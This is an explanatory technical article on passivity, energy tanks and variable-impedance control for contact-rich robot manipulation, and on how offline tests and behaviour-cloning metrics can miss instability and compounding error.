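# Learned robot control without passivity guarantees: instability and unsafe contact forces that tests can miss

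## What passivity means for a robot that touches things

Robots that insert plugs, open doors or polish surfaces have to press on things. Their commands increasingly come from a *policy*, a learned function that turns observations (camera images, joint positions, measured forces) into the robot's next action. Engineers mostly train and choose policies for task success, measured by how often the plug goes in or the door opens. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) complain that research on this method concentrates on success rates and learning speed and pays little attention to stability.

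When a robot touches an object, the two push on each other and form one dynamical system. That system may settle down or start to shake, and the tests may never have included it. Control engineers' main guarantee against the shaking is *passivity*, which means that the robot never gives out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has received since.

### Stable alone, unstable in contact

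A robot can behave perfectly well in free air and go unstable when it touches something harmless. Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, show this with about the simplest robot one can write down, a single mass $m$ with friction $b$. Its controller pushes in proportion to the position error, with gain $K_P$, and also in proportion to the error accumulated over time, with gain $K_I$. Alone, the robot is stable as long as $K_I < bK_P/m$. Now let it grasp an object of mass $m_e$. The controller is the same, but the mass it has to move is larger, and the condition becomes

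$$K_I < \frac{bK_P}{m+m_e}.$$

For any fixed gains, a heavy enough object will make the robot unstable. If $K_I$ is set at half its limit, which sounds cautious, the robot loses stability once the object has as much mass as the robot's own moving parts. Most robots far outweigh what they carry, so the problem rarely appears. Hogan and Buerger expect it in space or under water, where a robot may handle very large masses without having to hold them up.

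Their other example is closer to ordinary factory work. Real robots flex between the motor and the fingertip, so the example models the arm as two masses joined by a spring, with a controller that feeds back the measured contact force. When the arm touches nothing, it never becomes unstable with any non-negative gains. When it touches a sufficiently stiff spring, it can become unstable, and its oscillations then grow. A lump of metal and a spring contain no source of energy, so the energy in the growing motion must come from the robot's motors.

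### Springs and dampers

*Impedance control* is the usual way to make a robot's touch predictable. The controller makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper joined its hand to a point in space. Along one direction the motors produce the force

$$F_c = K(x_d - x) - Dv,$$

where $x$ is the position of the hand, $v$ its velocity, $x_d$ the rest position of the imaginary spring, $K$ its stiffness and $D$ the damping. Motion goes in and force comes out. *Admittance control* is the reverse arrangement: a sensor measures the contact force, the controller works out how an imaginary mass on a spring and damper would move under that force, and the robot follows that motion.

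A policy that drives an impedance controller typically moves the rest position $x_d$. If it places $x_d$ two centimetres inside a wall and the stiffness $K$ is 500 newtons per metre, the hand presses with 10 newtons. At 5,000 newtons per metre, the same command gives 100 newtons. This is why Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, that safety in contact cannot be judged from positions alone. Some policies also choose the stiffness. In the maze task that Zhang, Solak and colleagues use, a robot finds its way out by feeling the walls, and each action consists of two displacements and two stiffness values.

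Hogan and Buerger stress another advantage of regulating impedance. The force and motion at a contact depend on both the robot and the object, so predicting either requires a model of the object. But the relation between force and motion that the robot presents at the contact depends only on the robot, so we can ask whether that relation is safe before knowing what the robot will touch.

### The passivity inequality

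A *port* is a place where two systems exchange energy. For a robot hand, a force $F$ and a velocity $v$ describe it, and their product is the power that crosses it. A *storage function* $S(x)$ assigns to every state $x$ of the controlled robot a number that is never negative, usually an energy; the state now covers all positions and velocities along with whatever the controller keeps in memory. The robot is passive at the port if, for every force that the outside might apply and every time $t$,

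$$S(x(t)) - S(x(0)) \le \int_0^t F(s)^{\top} v(s)\, ds.$$

The left side is the change in stored energy since the start. On the right, $F$ is the force that the environment exerts on the robot, and $F^{\top}v$ is the power flowing into the robot, summed over all directions of motion. The integral of this power is the total energy that has entered through the port. When the robot pushes an object away, $F^{\top}v$ is negative and energy flows out. Since $S$ cannot fall below zero, the net outflow can never exceed $S(x(0))$, the energy stored at the start. In the lecture slides *Interaction Stability*, Hogan compares this to a store where one can deposit any amount but withdraw only what is there.

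The imaginary spring and damper pass this test as long as nobody touches their settings. Let the hand have mass $m$, and take as storage the kinetic energy plus the energy in the spring:

$$S = \tfrac12 mv^2 + \tfrac12 K(x_d-x)^2.$$

The hand obeys $m\dot v = F + K(x_d-x) - Dv$. If we differentiate $S$ and substitute this equation, the spring terms cancel and leave $\dot S = Fv - Dv^2$, which is never more than $Fv$. Integrating over time gives the inequality, and the energy lost in the damper is the margin by which it holds.

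The calculation holds $x_d$ fixed, as Hogan does in his stability proofs, but a policy can move it. If the policy moves the rest position at speed $v_d$, an extra term $K(x_d-x)v_d$ appears in $\dot S$. With the spring pressing at 10 newtons and the rest position advancing at 0.1 metres per second, the motors supply one extra watt. Raising the stiffness of a compressed spring also adds energy. So an impedance controller that is passive on its own need not stay passive when a policy changes its rest position or stiffness.

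### Why two passive systems are safe to join, and what the converse says

Suppose the robot and the object are both passive, with storage functions $S_r$ and $S_o$. Where they touch, they share a velocity and their forces are equal and opposite, so whatever power leaves one enters the other. Write down the passivity inequality for each and add them. The two integrals cancel:

$$S_r(t) + S_o(t) \le S_r(0) + S_o(0).$$

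The total energy of the robot and the object cannot grow unless something else pushes on them. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) use the term *contact stability* for this guarantee that energy stays bounded during an interaction. The argument assumes nothing about the object except that it is passive, so the object may be soft, stiff, nonlinear or of unknown shape, and the robot needs no model of it.

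How much the passivity guarantee covers depends on what the robot touches. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, call a physical environment "typically passive" because things like walls, doors and connectors have no motors. Another powered robot or a person who pushes back can generate energy, and the guarantee then holds only if the robot dissipates at least as much energy as that partner generates, as Zanella and colleagues point out.

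Arguments for passive control rely heavily on the converse of this result, which is that for any robot that is not passive, one can construct a passive environment that makes the pair unstable. In *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022), Califano, Rashad and colleagues credit the converse to a 2015 paper by the roboticist Stefano Stramigioli. As Khong and van der Schaft describe the construction, one chooses any amount of energy and constructs a passive system that extracts more than that from the robot. Colgate and Hogan had proved a version in 1988 for linear systems with one input and one output.

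Khong and van der Schaft sharpen the claim for robots whose behaviour is the sum of a linear part that does not change over time and a passive linear part that may change. A single bound on how strongly disturbances are amplified can hold for all passive partners only if the robot is *output strictly passive*, meaning passive with a margin that grows with the square of its velocity. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) contains a variant in which the robot need only be passive. It states that a system that is stable alone remains stable with every output strictly passive partner if and only if the system is passive. A robot with a neural network in the loop will not in general satisfy the linearity conditions in Khong and van der Schaft's theorem, so the argument for learned policies relies mainly on Stramigioli's construction, which covers nonlinear systems but shows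 a looser kind of instability.

The word to watch in the converse is "some". It promises one destabilising environment somewhere among all the passive ones, and does not say that the robot will meet it. An example from Khong and van der Schaft makes the gap visible. Take a mass of 1 kilogram with negative damping, so that instead of friction it feels a push of 1 newton in its direction of travel for every metre per second of speed. This is not passive. Attach it to an ideal spring of 10 newtons per metre and the oscillation grows, doubling in size about every 1.4 seconds. Now let the same spring yield under load, its stretch relaxing at a rate of 2 per second. The pair is stable and the oscillation dies away. Both springs are passive and the mass has not changed. (The stiffness has to be high enough as well, a condition that the paper leaves out; here anything above 2 newtons per metre will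 do.)

A proof that a policy is not passive shows that it can't be guaranteed to stay stable against everything the robot might touch. Whether it will shake against a particular door depends on the door. Control engineers disagree about whether a robot should have to be passive regardless of its task.

### The energy tank and the energy-flow limit

Few learned policies are passive by construction, but an *energy tank* can make them passive from outside. The tank is a variable $T$ in the controller's software that tracks how many joules the motors may still put into the robot. The controller subtracts any work the motors do on the robot from $T$. When the robot drives the motors backwards, the basic version adds that energy back. The policy's commands go through unchanged while $T$ stays above a small threshold. If $T$ drops below it, the controller sets the commanded force to zero until energy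 flows back or a supervising program adds more.

The proof of passivity takes one line. Any energy the motors give the robot comes out of the tank, so if the storage function includes the tank's energy, the total can rise only through the contact port. This holds for any policy, however it was trained.

Califano and colleagues work through an example that shows the tank's limited effect. A constant force of 1 newton accelerates a mass of 1 kilogram from rest, with 1 joule in the tank. After $t$ seconds the tank holds $1 - t^2/2$ joules, so it is empty after about 1.4 seconds. Until then it has no effect. Once it is empty, the motor is off and supplies no more energy, but the tank does not brake the mass. Without friction, the mass keeps moving at 1.4 metres per second.

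The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on how much energy the tank starts with. If that amount is very large, the formal proof still holds, but Zanella and colleagues warn that the robot can show "practically unstable behaviors." Designers sometimes cap the tank's level so that returning energy cannot fill it indefinitely.

Even a modest energy allowance can leave the tank too fast. Releasing one joule in ten milliseconds instead of one second raises the average power from 1 watt, a gentle push, to 100 watts. An *energy-flow limit* caps the power that may leave the tank. Zhang, Solak and colleagues call this cap necessary for passivity, while Califano and colleagues treat it as a safety measure against sudden discharge. The passivity inequality supports Califano and colleagues' view, since it bounds the total energy and has no term for how quickly the energy leaves. The cap does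 help a little in enforcing the energy budget, because a computer that checks the tank once per control step can, between checks, draw more energy than the tank holds, and limiting the power limits that excess.

### Four properties that people run together

A robot can easily have any one of task success, stability, passivity and a force limit without the others. Task success is a score. Stability is a property of a particular robot and a particular object together, while passivity is a property of the robot alone, at a given port. A *force limit* caps how hard the robot may press.

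Passivity is distinct from task success, stability and safe contact force. An arm with its motors switched off is passive but fails every task. The mass with negative damping is stable on the yielding spring but is not passive. A passive system also need not come to rest. A frictionless mass coasts forever after one push, and Hogan's slides state that passivity is not stability. The 5,000-newton-per-metre spring with its fixed rest position inside the wall is passive and makes stable contact, yet the hand presses with 100 newtons. A passivity proof does not rule out such a force, because the force that a given amount of energy produces depends on the stiffness of the contact. Conversely, a controller that limits every force to 20 newtons can still shake an object back and forth, adding energy on every stroke.

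Zhang, Solak and colleagues give their policy three separate constraints in training: one on measured force, one on the energy tank's level and one on the flow out of the tank. "Safe" could refer to any of them. Califano and colleagues call the common claim that safety requires passivity naive.

### Two kinds of test

An *offline test* feeds the policy recorded observations and compares its commands with the recorded ones. No robot moves and the policy's commands don't affect the next observation, so they send no power through any port. Contact instability therefore cannot occur in the test, and even a perfect score gives no information about it.

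A *simulation test* closes the loop, because a physics program computes how the robot and the object respond to each command and the policy acts on the result. Instability can appear here, but only with the objects, stiffness and friction that someone has chosen for the simulator, and only if the run lasts long enough. The mass on the ideal spring shows how slow the growth can be. If its oscillation starts at a tenth of a millimetre, it reaches a centimetre after about nine seconds. After five seconds it is only a little over one millimetre, so an episode that ends then passes a success criterion with a two-millimetre tolerance. The simulator computes the force and velocity at the contact at every step, so logging the energy through the port would take almost no extra work, but a success rate does not measure that energy.

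## A spring whose stiffness changes while the arm moves

A fixed spring and damper are passive. Suppose that a policy now changes the stiffness $K$ while the arm moves and leaves the rest position alone. Let $x$ now be the hand's displacement from that rest position. The stored energy $S$ is still the kinetic energy plus the energy in the spring, but $K$ depends on time, and differentiating gives one new term:

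$$\dot S = Fv - Dv^2 + \tfrac12 \dot K x^2.$$

The new term is positive whenever the stiffness rises while the hand is away from the rest position, and it grows with the square of the displacement. The motors deliver this energy a little later, when the stiffer spring pulls the hand back. In *Control and Learning of Compliant Manipulation Skills*, Kronander (2015) derives the same balance for an arm moving in several directions and notes that it proves stability only while the stiffness is constant or falling.

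Keeping the stiffness constant would remove the term, but some tasks need it to change. Kronander had a robot arm strike matches. With every joint stiff, the arm lit the match without breaking it in 3 of 20 trials. With the elbow soft throughout, it also succeeded in 3 of 20, and most of the failures came from missing the box. When the elbow softened only during the strike, it succeeded in 17 of 20.

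### A swing that grows

The maze policy of Zhang, Solak and colleagues can set the stiffness anywhere between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If it switches from the lowest stiffness to the highest while the hand is displaced by 3 centimetres, the stored energy jumps from 0.135 to 0.45 joules. The switch adds 0.315 joules, about enough to lift a 100-gram apple by 32 centimetres.

One such switch does little harm. But consider a policy that has learned to yield when the hand moves away from its target and to pull firmly when the hand returns, which sounds like good manners in a robot. On a swinging arm, this rule stiffens the spring at full stretch and softens it at the midpoint. Softening there takes no energy back, because $x$ is zero. Without damping, all the energy of the stiff spring becomes motion, and the soft spring then has to absorb it:

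$$\tfrac12 \cdot 300\, x_1^2 = \tfrac12 \cdot 1000\, x_0^2, \qquad x_1 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1000}{300}}\; x_0 \approx 1.83\, x_0.$$

The swing grows by this factor every half-cycle, from 3 centimetres to 5.5, then 10, then 18. With a moving mass of 3 kilograms, reaching 18 centimetres takes about 0.7 seconds, without the arm touching anything. *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control* (Kronander and Billard, 2016) also reports simulations in which varying the impedance makes an arm unstable without any contact.

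Whether the swing grows or shrinks depends on when the stiffness changes. If the policy softens at full stretch and stiffens at the midpoint, it uses the same two values equally often, but the swing shrinks to 55 per cent of its size every half-cycle, even without damping. A check that each commanded stiffness lies in the permitted range would pass both policies.

Damping changes the outcome too. The usual measure is the damping ratio $z = D/(2\sqrt{mK})$, which equals 1 when the hand returns as fast as it can without overshooting (*critical damping*). If the controller adjusts $D$ to keep the same ratio at both stiffnesses, the growth factor per half-cycle becomes

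$$1.83\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi z}{\sqrt{1-z^2}}\right).$$

With a damping ratio of about 0.19, the swing stays the same size from one half-cycle to the next. At 0.1 it grows by a third every half-cycle, and at 0.3 it shrinks by about a third.

The well-damped arm is still not passive. If something slowly moves the arm's hand out by 3 centimetres and back, it puts 0.135 joules into the soft spring on the way out and receives 0.45 joules from the stiff spring on the way back. The damper absorbs a negligible amount if the motion is slow enough, so whatever moves the hand can draw nearly 0.315 joules on every stroke, indefinitely. Losing passivity makes instability possible but not certain, and this arm still settles when left alone.

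Gripping a passive object can make a stable arm unstable. When the 3-kilogram arm with a damping ratio of 0.3 grips a loose mass, the damper stays the same but the added mass lowers the ratio. Above about 4.6 kilograms of added mass, the ratio falls below the stability threshold. With a 10-kilogram object, the swing grows by about 16 per cent every half-cycle. Tests that used only objects below the 4.6-kilogram limit would have shown a stable robot.

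### Moving the rest position

Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery* that moving the rest position also makes the arm lose its passivity, even at constant stiffness. With the stiffness at 1,000 newtons per metre and the hand at rest, a 3-centimetre jump in the rest position immediately stores 0.45 joules in the spring, more than the stiffness switch did.

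Suppose the policy repeatedly moves the spring's rest position between 5 millimetres left and 5 millimetres right of centre, each time away from the hand when the hand is farthest from centre. Without damping, the swing grows by a centimetre every half-cycle. With a damping ratio of 0.1, it levels off at about 3.2 centimetres, whereas the stiffness switches make it grow without limit at the same damping ratio. Each jump adds energy in proportion to the size of the swing, while each stiffness switch adds energy in proportion to the square of that size. The damper's losses also grow with the square, so they catch up with the energy added by the jumps but not with the energy added by the switches. Even after the swing levels off, the arm draws energy from its motors on every stroke.

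Proofs about variable stiffness often leave this energy out. Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues, like several later groups, define the port by the contact force and the hand's velocity relative to the moving rest position. In the earlier example, the spring presses with 10 newtons while its rest position advances at 0.1 metres per second. If the load moves away at that speed, the extra watt goes into the load, but the relative velocity is zero, so the power at the port as they define it is also zero. Such a proof covers changes of stiffness, but it covers the energy at the real contact only if the rest position is fixed.

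### Limiting how fast the spring may stiffen

Kronander and Billard propose a condition that ties the rise in stiffness to the damping. It rests on a different storage function, one that mixes velocity and displacement. Along one direction, with a constant $\alpha > 0$, it is

$$V = \tfrac12 m(v+\alpha x)^2 + \tfrac12 (K + \alpha D - \alpha^2 m)\,x^2,$$

and when no outside force acts, its rate of change is

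$$\dot V = -(D-\alpha m)v^2 + \tfrac12(\dot K + \alpha \dot D - 2\alpha K)\,x^2.$$

The ordinary energy has nothing to set against $\tfrac12\dot K x^2$ when the hand is momentarily still. Here the term $-2\alpha K$ offsets it at every displacement. The arm is therefore stable if some $\alpha$ satisfies both $\alpha m \le D$ and $\dot K + \alpha\dot D \le 2\alpha K$ at all times. With constant damping, the best choice is $\alpha = D/m$, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

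$$\frac{\dot K}{K} \le \frac{2D}{m}.$$

For the 3-kilogram arm with a damping of 6 newton-seconds per metre (a ratio of 0.1 at the soft setting), the stiffness must take at least 0.3 seconds to rise from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre. The half-swing in the example takes 0.24 seconds, so the policy can no longer add energy to the arm that way. With ten times the damping, the minimum falls to 0.03 seconds. The condition includes the damping's rate of change because damping that rises too fast can stop the arm before it reaches its target.

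Because the condition does not depend on the arm's position or velocity, an engineer can check a planned stiffness profile before the robot moves. A policy that reacts to what it senses has no fixed profile to check, but a few lines of code can keep its stiffness output from changing faster than the condition allows.

Kronander checked three existing stiffness profiles against the limit: the match-striking one, one for a reaching movement, and one that a reinforcement-learning algorithm found for a robot arm. All three satisfied it, assuming critical damping. Kronander also remarks that varying stiffness rarely causes instability in practice, which is consistent with the worked example, where growth requires both weak damping and badly timed stiffness changes.

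The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It rules out every instantaneous rise in stiffness, including switches after which the oscillations die away at a damping ratio of 0.3. It also requires a constant inertia $m$. A real arm's inertia changes with its posture, so the controller needs an accurate model to cancel the changes, and Kronander says that the method does not apply to simpler impedance controllers that do not cancel them. Picking up an object also increases $m$, so a limit on how fast stiffness may rise is too high if it was calculated for the empty hand. More seriously for contact, the theorem assumes that no external force acts.

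### Paying for stiffness from a tank

Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2013), in *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness*, let the stiffness change in any way and use an energy tank to supply the energy those changes require. They intended the method for surgery, where a needle crosses layers of tissue that need different stiffnesses, and tested it on a seven-joint arm in a mock puncturing task.

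In the extended version by Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues, the stiffness is the sum of a constant part $K_c$ and a variable part $K_v$. The storage function contains only the constant spring. The controller treats the variable part as an extra force, $-K_v x$, and books its work to the tank, whose level changes as

$$\dot T = Dv^2 + K_v x v.$$

The tank gains all the energy the damper dissipates. It also gains energy when the hand moves outward against the extra spring, and loses energy when that spring pulls the hand back. Passivity then follows as it does for the basic tank. When the tank reaches its minimum energy level, the controller removes $K_v$ and the arm keeps its constant stiffness.

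Suppose the undamped swinging arm has a tank holding 1 joule and a constant stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. The first return stroke takes 0.315 joules from the tank. The second would take 1.05 joules, so the tank empties partway through. From then on the spring stays soft, and the arm swings at a steady 8.7 centimetres. With 10 joules in the tank, the swing would have reached 26 centimetres. The tank therefore stops the swing from growing, but the final size depends on the tank's initial energy.

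Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi's controller guarantees passivity for any requested stiffness, but whether the arm gets that stiffness depends on the energy in the tank. In one of Kronander's simulations, a constant force pushed an arm away from its target at intervals. The tank controller fell back to the constant stiffness mainly during the pushes, when the displacement was large and stiffening took the most energy. An ordinary impedance controller, running a profile that had passed the speed-limit check, delivered the requested stiffness throughout. Kronander sees the tank controller's behavior as an example of a general weakness in methods that use the robot's measured state to decide whether to allow a stiffness change.

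Dropping $K_v$ all at once also produces a jump in the commanded force. *A Novel Safety Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* replaces the on-off switch with a tank whose limits take effect gradually, and it bounds power as well as energy.

### Choosing the stiffness at every control step

Recent controllers solve a small optimisation problem at each step: they find the permitted settings closest to the ones requested. Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, do without a tank and vary the virtual mass $m_v$, the inertia that the arm presents to anyone who pushes it. Along one direction, their constraint is

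$$\tfrac12 \dot m_v v^2 + \tfrac12 \dot K x^2 \le Dv^2,$$

with $v$ again measured relative to the rest position. If the hand is moving, the controller can make it lighter and spend the kinetic energy this frees on a stiffer spring. The sums involved are modest. A virtual mass of 3 kilograms at 0.2 metres per second holds 0.06 joules, and reducing it to a tenth, the lowest value that Dinc and colleagues allow, frees 0.054. That is about a sixth of what the switch at 3 centimetres costs.

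At full stretch $v$ is zero, so the constraint forbids any rise in stiffness. This blocks the pumping policy completely. It also stops a motionless hand pressing against a wall from stiffening in the direction of the press. A tank would allow that stiffening without losing energy, since the extra force does no work until the wall moves.

Dinc and colleagues ran their controller on a seven-joint arm that followed a moving target while a person pushed it. The requested stiffness varied between 400 and 600 newtons per metre, and in some runs it changed in nearly instantaneous steps. The arm tracked the requested stiffness closely. A tank controller given the same steps ran out of energy after about 15 seconds, but how long a tank lasts depends on how much energy it starts with, so this result doesn't show which method is better. In a simulation with the same steps, Kronander and Billard's condition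 failed for virtual masses above 1.5 kilograms. The condition could therefore no longer certify the profile, but this doesn't show that the arm would go unstable.

The method needs an accurate rigid-body model of the robot and a measurement of the contact force. Using the measured force may cause instability. To make an arm feel lighter than it is, the controller feeds that force back to the motors, and Hogan and Buerger's flexible two-mass arm became unstable against a stiff spring under this kind of feedback. A proof for a rigid arm cannot rule this out, and the experiments tested pushes by a person rather than hard contact.

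Dalle Vedove, Lamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Passivity-Based Variable Impedance Controller for Incremental Learning of Periodic Interactive Tasks*, combine the optimisation with a tank. A worker guides the arm through a wiping motion by hand, and the robot then repeats it. At each step the controller searches for a stiffness that will produce the desired contact force without emptying the tank. It also limits the energy flow and bounds the contact force, but the force bounds apply to the force that a spring-damper model predicts, so how well they limit the actual force depends on the model. The controller treats a large inflow of energy to the tank as a sign that a person is guiding the arm, and returns to learning.

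### Stiffness learned from people

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee*, learn the stiffness from human demonstrations. A person guides the arm through a massage on a silicone dummy while sensors record force and motion. The method finds the stiffness that best fits the measured force over short stretches of the recording, then learns stiffness as a function of the hand's position.

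To make the learned stiffness safe to use, they modify Kronander and Billard's storage function so that the condition no longer includes the rate of change of the damping. For a critically damped arm moving in one direction, the new condition lets the stiffness increase faster. When the damping is constant, that rate is zero and both conditions give the same limit, $\dot K/K \le 2D/m$.

Their passivity claim also does not bound the energy that the arm can deliver to the body under its hand. The inequality they prove has the usual form, but it multiplies the contact force by $v + \alpha x$ instead of the velocity $v$, and that product is not power. If someone holds the hand still at a displacement of 3 centimetres against a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre, the force is 30 newtons and no work is done. Yet with $\alpha$ at 2 per second, the right-hand side of the inequality grows by 1.8 joules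 every second. That accumulated total would allow the robot to give out real energy later without violating the inequality. Their condition does ensure that the arm settles when nothing touches it.

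## An imitating policy with small error on recorded data and large error in motion

The maze policy learns by trial and error, but many other manipulation policies learn from recordings. In this method, called *behaviour cloning*, a person steers the robot through the task, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded command for each recorded observation. The usual test is offline, on recordings kept out of training.

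Recordings contain only the situations the demonstrator encountered. A small mistake puts the robot just outside those situations, where nobody recorded the right command, and a poor command there makes the next mistake larger. Roboticists call this *compounding error*.

### A tenth of a millimetre

Let $x_t$ be the hand's deviation from the recorded path at step $t$, in one direction. Suppose that the arm on its own loses 5 per cent of any deviation per step, and that the policy adds a correction $u_t$:

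$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + u_t.$$

The expert commands $u = -0.05x$, so deviations shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. The learned policy commands $u = +0.15x$, so they grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. On the path, $x$ is zero and both command $u = 0$. If the recordings stay on the path, the learned policy gets a perfect offline score, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that score.

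If play in a gear pushes the hand 0.1 millimetres off the path, the expert reduces the deviation to 0.0005 millimetres after 50 steps, while the learned policy increases it to 11.7 millimetres. Real recordings scatter a little around the path, but at a deviation of 0.1 millimetres the two commands differ by only 0.02 millimetres, which is easy to miss in an average over a whole task.

In free air, a deviation of 12 millimetres makes the robot miss the hole. If the deviation is instead in the rest position of the imaginary spring, and points into a hard surface that the demonstrator only just touched, the hand presses on the surface. The force is about 6 newtons at a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and 59 newtons at 5,000. Ten more steps would raise the 59 newtons to about 150. These figures are for a policy that bases each command on its own previous one. If the policy uses the measured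 position of the hand, the surface keeps the measured deviation near zero and the growth stops.

### The lower bound

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that small imitation errors can grow large in motion even when the robot is stable and the expert is smooth. In their setting, the state follows a smooth rule $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ without noise, and the expert is a smooth function of the state. The system is exponentially stable both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. This means that if two runs start apart or receive different commands, the effect of each difference fades by a constant factor per step. The learner gets $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each but does not know $f$.

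The theorem compares two errors. The error on the expert's states is the typical difference between the policy's command and the expert's while the expert is in control, summed over the $H$ steps. An offline test estimates this error. The execution error is the extra cost incurred when the policy is in control, for a cost that changes gradually with state and command.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which some learning method always gets the first error down to a constant times $\varepsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as a power of $n$. Yet for any method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family gives

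$$\text{execution error} \;\ge\; c\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit the steepness and curvature of the policy's response. A policy is simple if its average command is a smooth function of the current state alone and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 for 50 steps and 130 for 100. It doubles every 14 steps, so if $\varepsilon_n$ is $1/n$, a task 14 steps longer needs twice as many demonstrations to keep the same bound. The large errors also occur with a fixed probability, so they are not just rare extreme cases that raise the average.

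The result covers every method that learns only from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. More data helps. For a fixed task length, the bound falls to zero as $n$ grows, because a policy that copies perfectly never leaves the path in a world without noise. But disturbances will push a real robot off the path, and copying the path perfectly does not determine what the robot does next.

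The execution error depends on whether the policy and the real robot are stable together. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if they are, this error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the task. For example, a loop that multiplies deviations by 0.9 at each step amplifies the effect of a command error by a factor of at most 10. The offline score does not measure this factor.

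### Two robots with the same recordings

The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the recordings and need opposite treatment. Each has two directions of motion. The demonstrations move only along the second, so the policy must guess how to respond to a deviation along the first, say with a command $a$ times the deviation. With one choice of the construction's parameter, the deviation then grows or shrinks per step by

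$$1.25 + a \quad\text{in one system and}\quad -0.9375 + a \quad\text{in the other.}$$

A deviation dies out only if its factor lies between $-1$ and $1$. That range is 2 wide, but the two factors always differ by 2.1875, so the policy is unstable in at least one of the two systems for any value of $a$.

The first system has a factor above 1 at $a=0$, although the coupling between its two directions keeps it stable when left alone. The expert's commands along the recorded direction cancel that coupling, and the expert compensates with a command along the other direction, which no recording contains. A policy that copies only the recorded commands removes the coupling without compensating for it. Sending no commands would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert.

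Something must still push the system in the unrecorded direction, so half the runs start in a separate region where the expert's command is a complicated function that the policy can learn only to within about $\varepsilon_n$. The policy's error on the first step of these runs provides the push.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of the system and trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations. As an ordinary behaviour-cloning network trained, its validation loss fell while its deviation in execution rose. Over long runs, random commands deviated less than every learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone. That comparison counts only deviation in the direction where the expert stays at zero, so it doesn't mean that random commands would do the task. The simulation implements the worst case from the proof, so it shows that standard training methods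 fail on such a system but not how often real tasks resemble it.

If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor rises to $2^H$, up to a ceiling, so an error of one thousandth reaches the order of 1 in ten steps. This holds for any policy, including one that is random, changes abruptly or depends on the whole history. However, the construction needs many state variables, about 37 for a 50-step task.

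### How much richer policies and better data help

The bound is a worst case over a family. No method of the stated kind is safe on every member, but the bound does not establish whether a particular arm and task behave like a bad one. It also assumes that the engineer does not know the dynamics $f$. An engineer who knew $f$ could restrict training to policies that stabilise it.

This particular construction fails if any one of the three requirements (smoothness, state-independent randomness, dependence on the current state alone) is dropped. For example, if a system multiplies a deviation by a factor of known size but unknown sign, a policy can alternate between the two possible corrections. One of them must be right, so the deviation is removed within two steps, though the wrong one may more than double it first. Simchowitz and colleagues still prove exponential growth for a broad class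 of smooth policies whose randomness varies with the state, but only up to a ceiling that shrinks with more data, and mostly through rare bad runs.

The richer policy that robots use most is *action chunking*, in which the network predicts a sequence of commands and the robot executes several before the network gets a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks keep the execution error within a constant factor of the offline error, regardless of task length. Their proof assumes that the system is stable when left alone and that the chunk matches what some policy would do in some model where that policy is stable, though the model may be wrong.

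The scalar example shows why this can work. Suppose that the learned response $+0.15x$ is paired with a model in which the arm keeps 75 per cent of a deviation per step instead of 95. In that model, deviations are multiplied by 0.9 each step, so the commands in a chunk shrink by the same factor. On the real arm, a deviation after $\ell$ steps of one chunk is $4(0.95)^\ell - 3(0.9)^\ell$ times its starting value. Over a full chunk, this factor is 1.1 for one-step chunks, as before, and 1.35 for chunks of 10 steps, which turn a deviation of 0.1 millimetres into 0.45 after 50 steps. With chunks of 25 steps, the same deviation first rises by about a third, then falls, and is 0.08 millimetres after 50 steps.

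However, the robot then goes 25 steps without reacting to anything its policy could have noticed, such as a surface that is closer than expected. The stability assumption may also fail in contact. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues justify it by the low-level controller that drives the hand to each commanded position, but Hogan and Buerger's flexible arm shows that a controller can be stable in free air and unstable against a stiff spring. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing somewhat longer chunks greatly improved success, while predicting long chunks and executing only the first command did not bring the same gain. Chunking severely hurt performance on a simulated running robot, which is not stable when left alone.

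Researchers disagree on why chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting in which the error over $H$ steps can compound as $2^H$ without chunks and as $(k+1)^{H/k}$ with chunks of $k$ steps. Over 50 steps, chunks of 10 reduce this factor from about $10^{15}$ to about 160,000, but a policy that acts with a delay does equally well. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) finds that compounding error affects how many steps a robot should execute at a time, but that whether the demonstrator's actions depended on more than the current state made a bigger difference.

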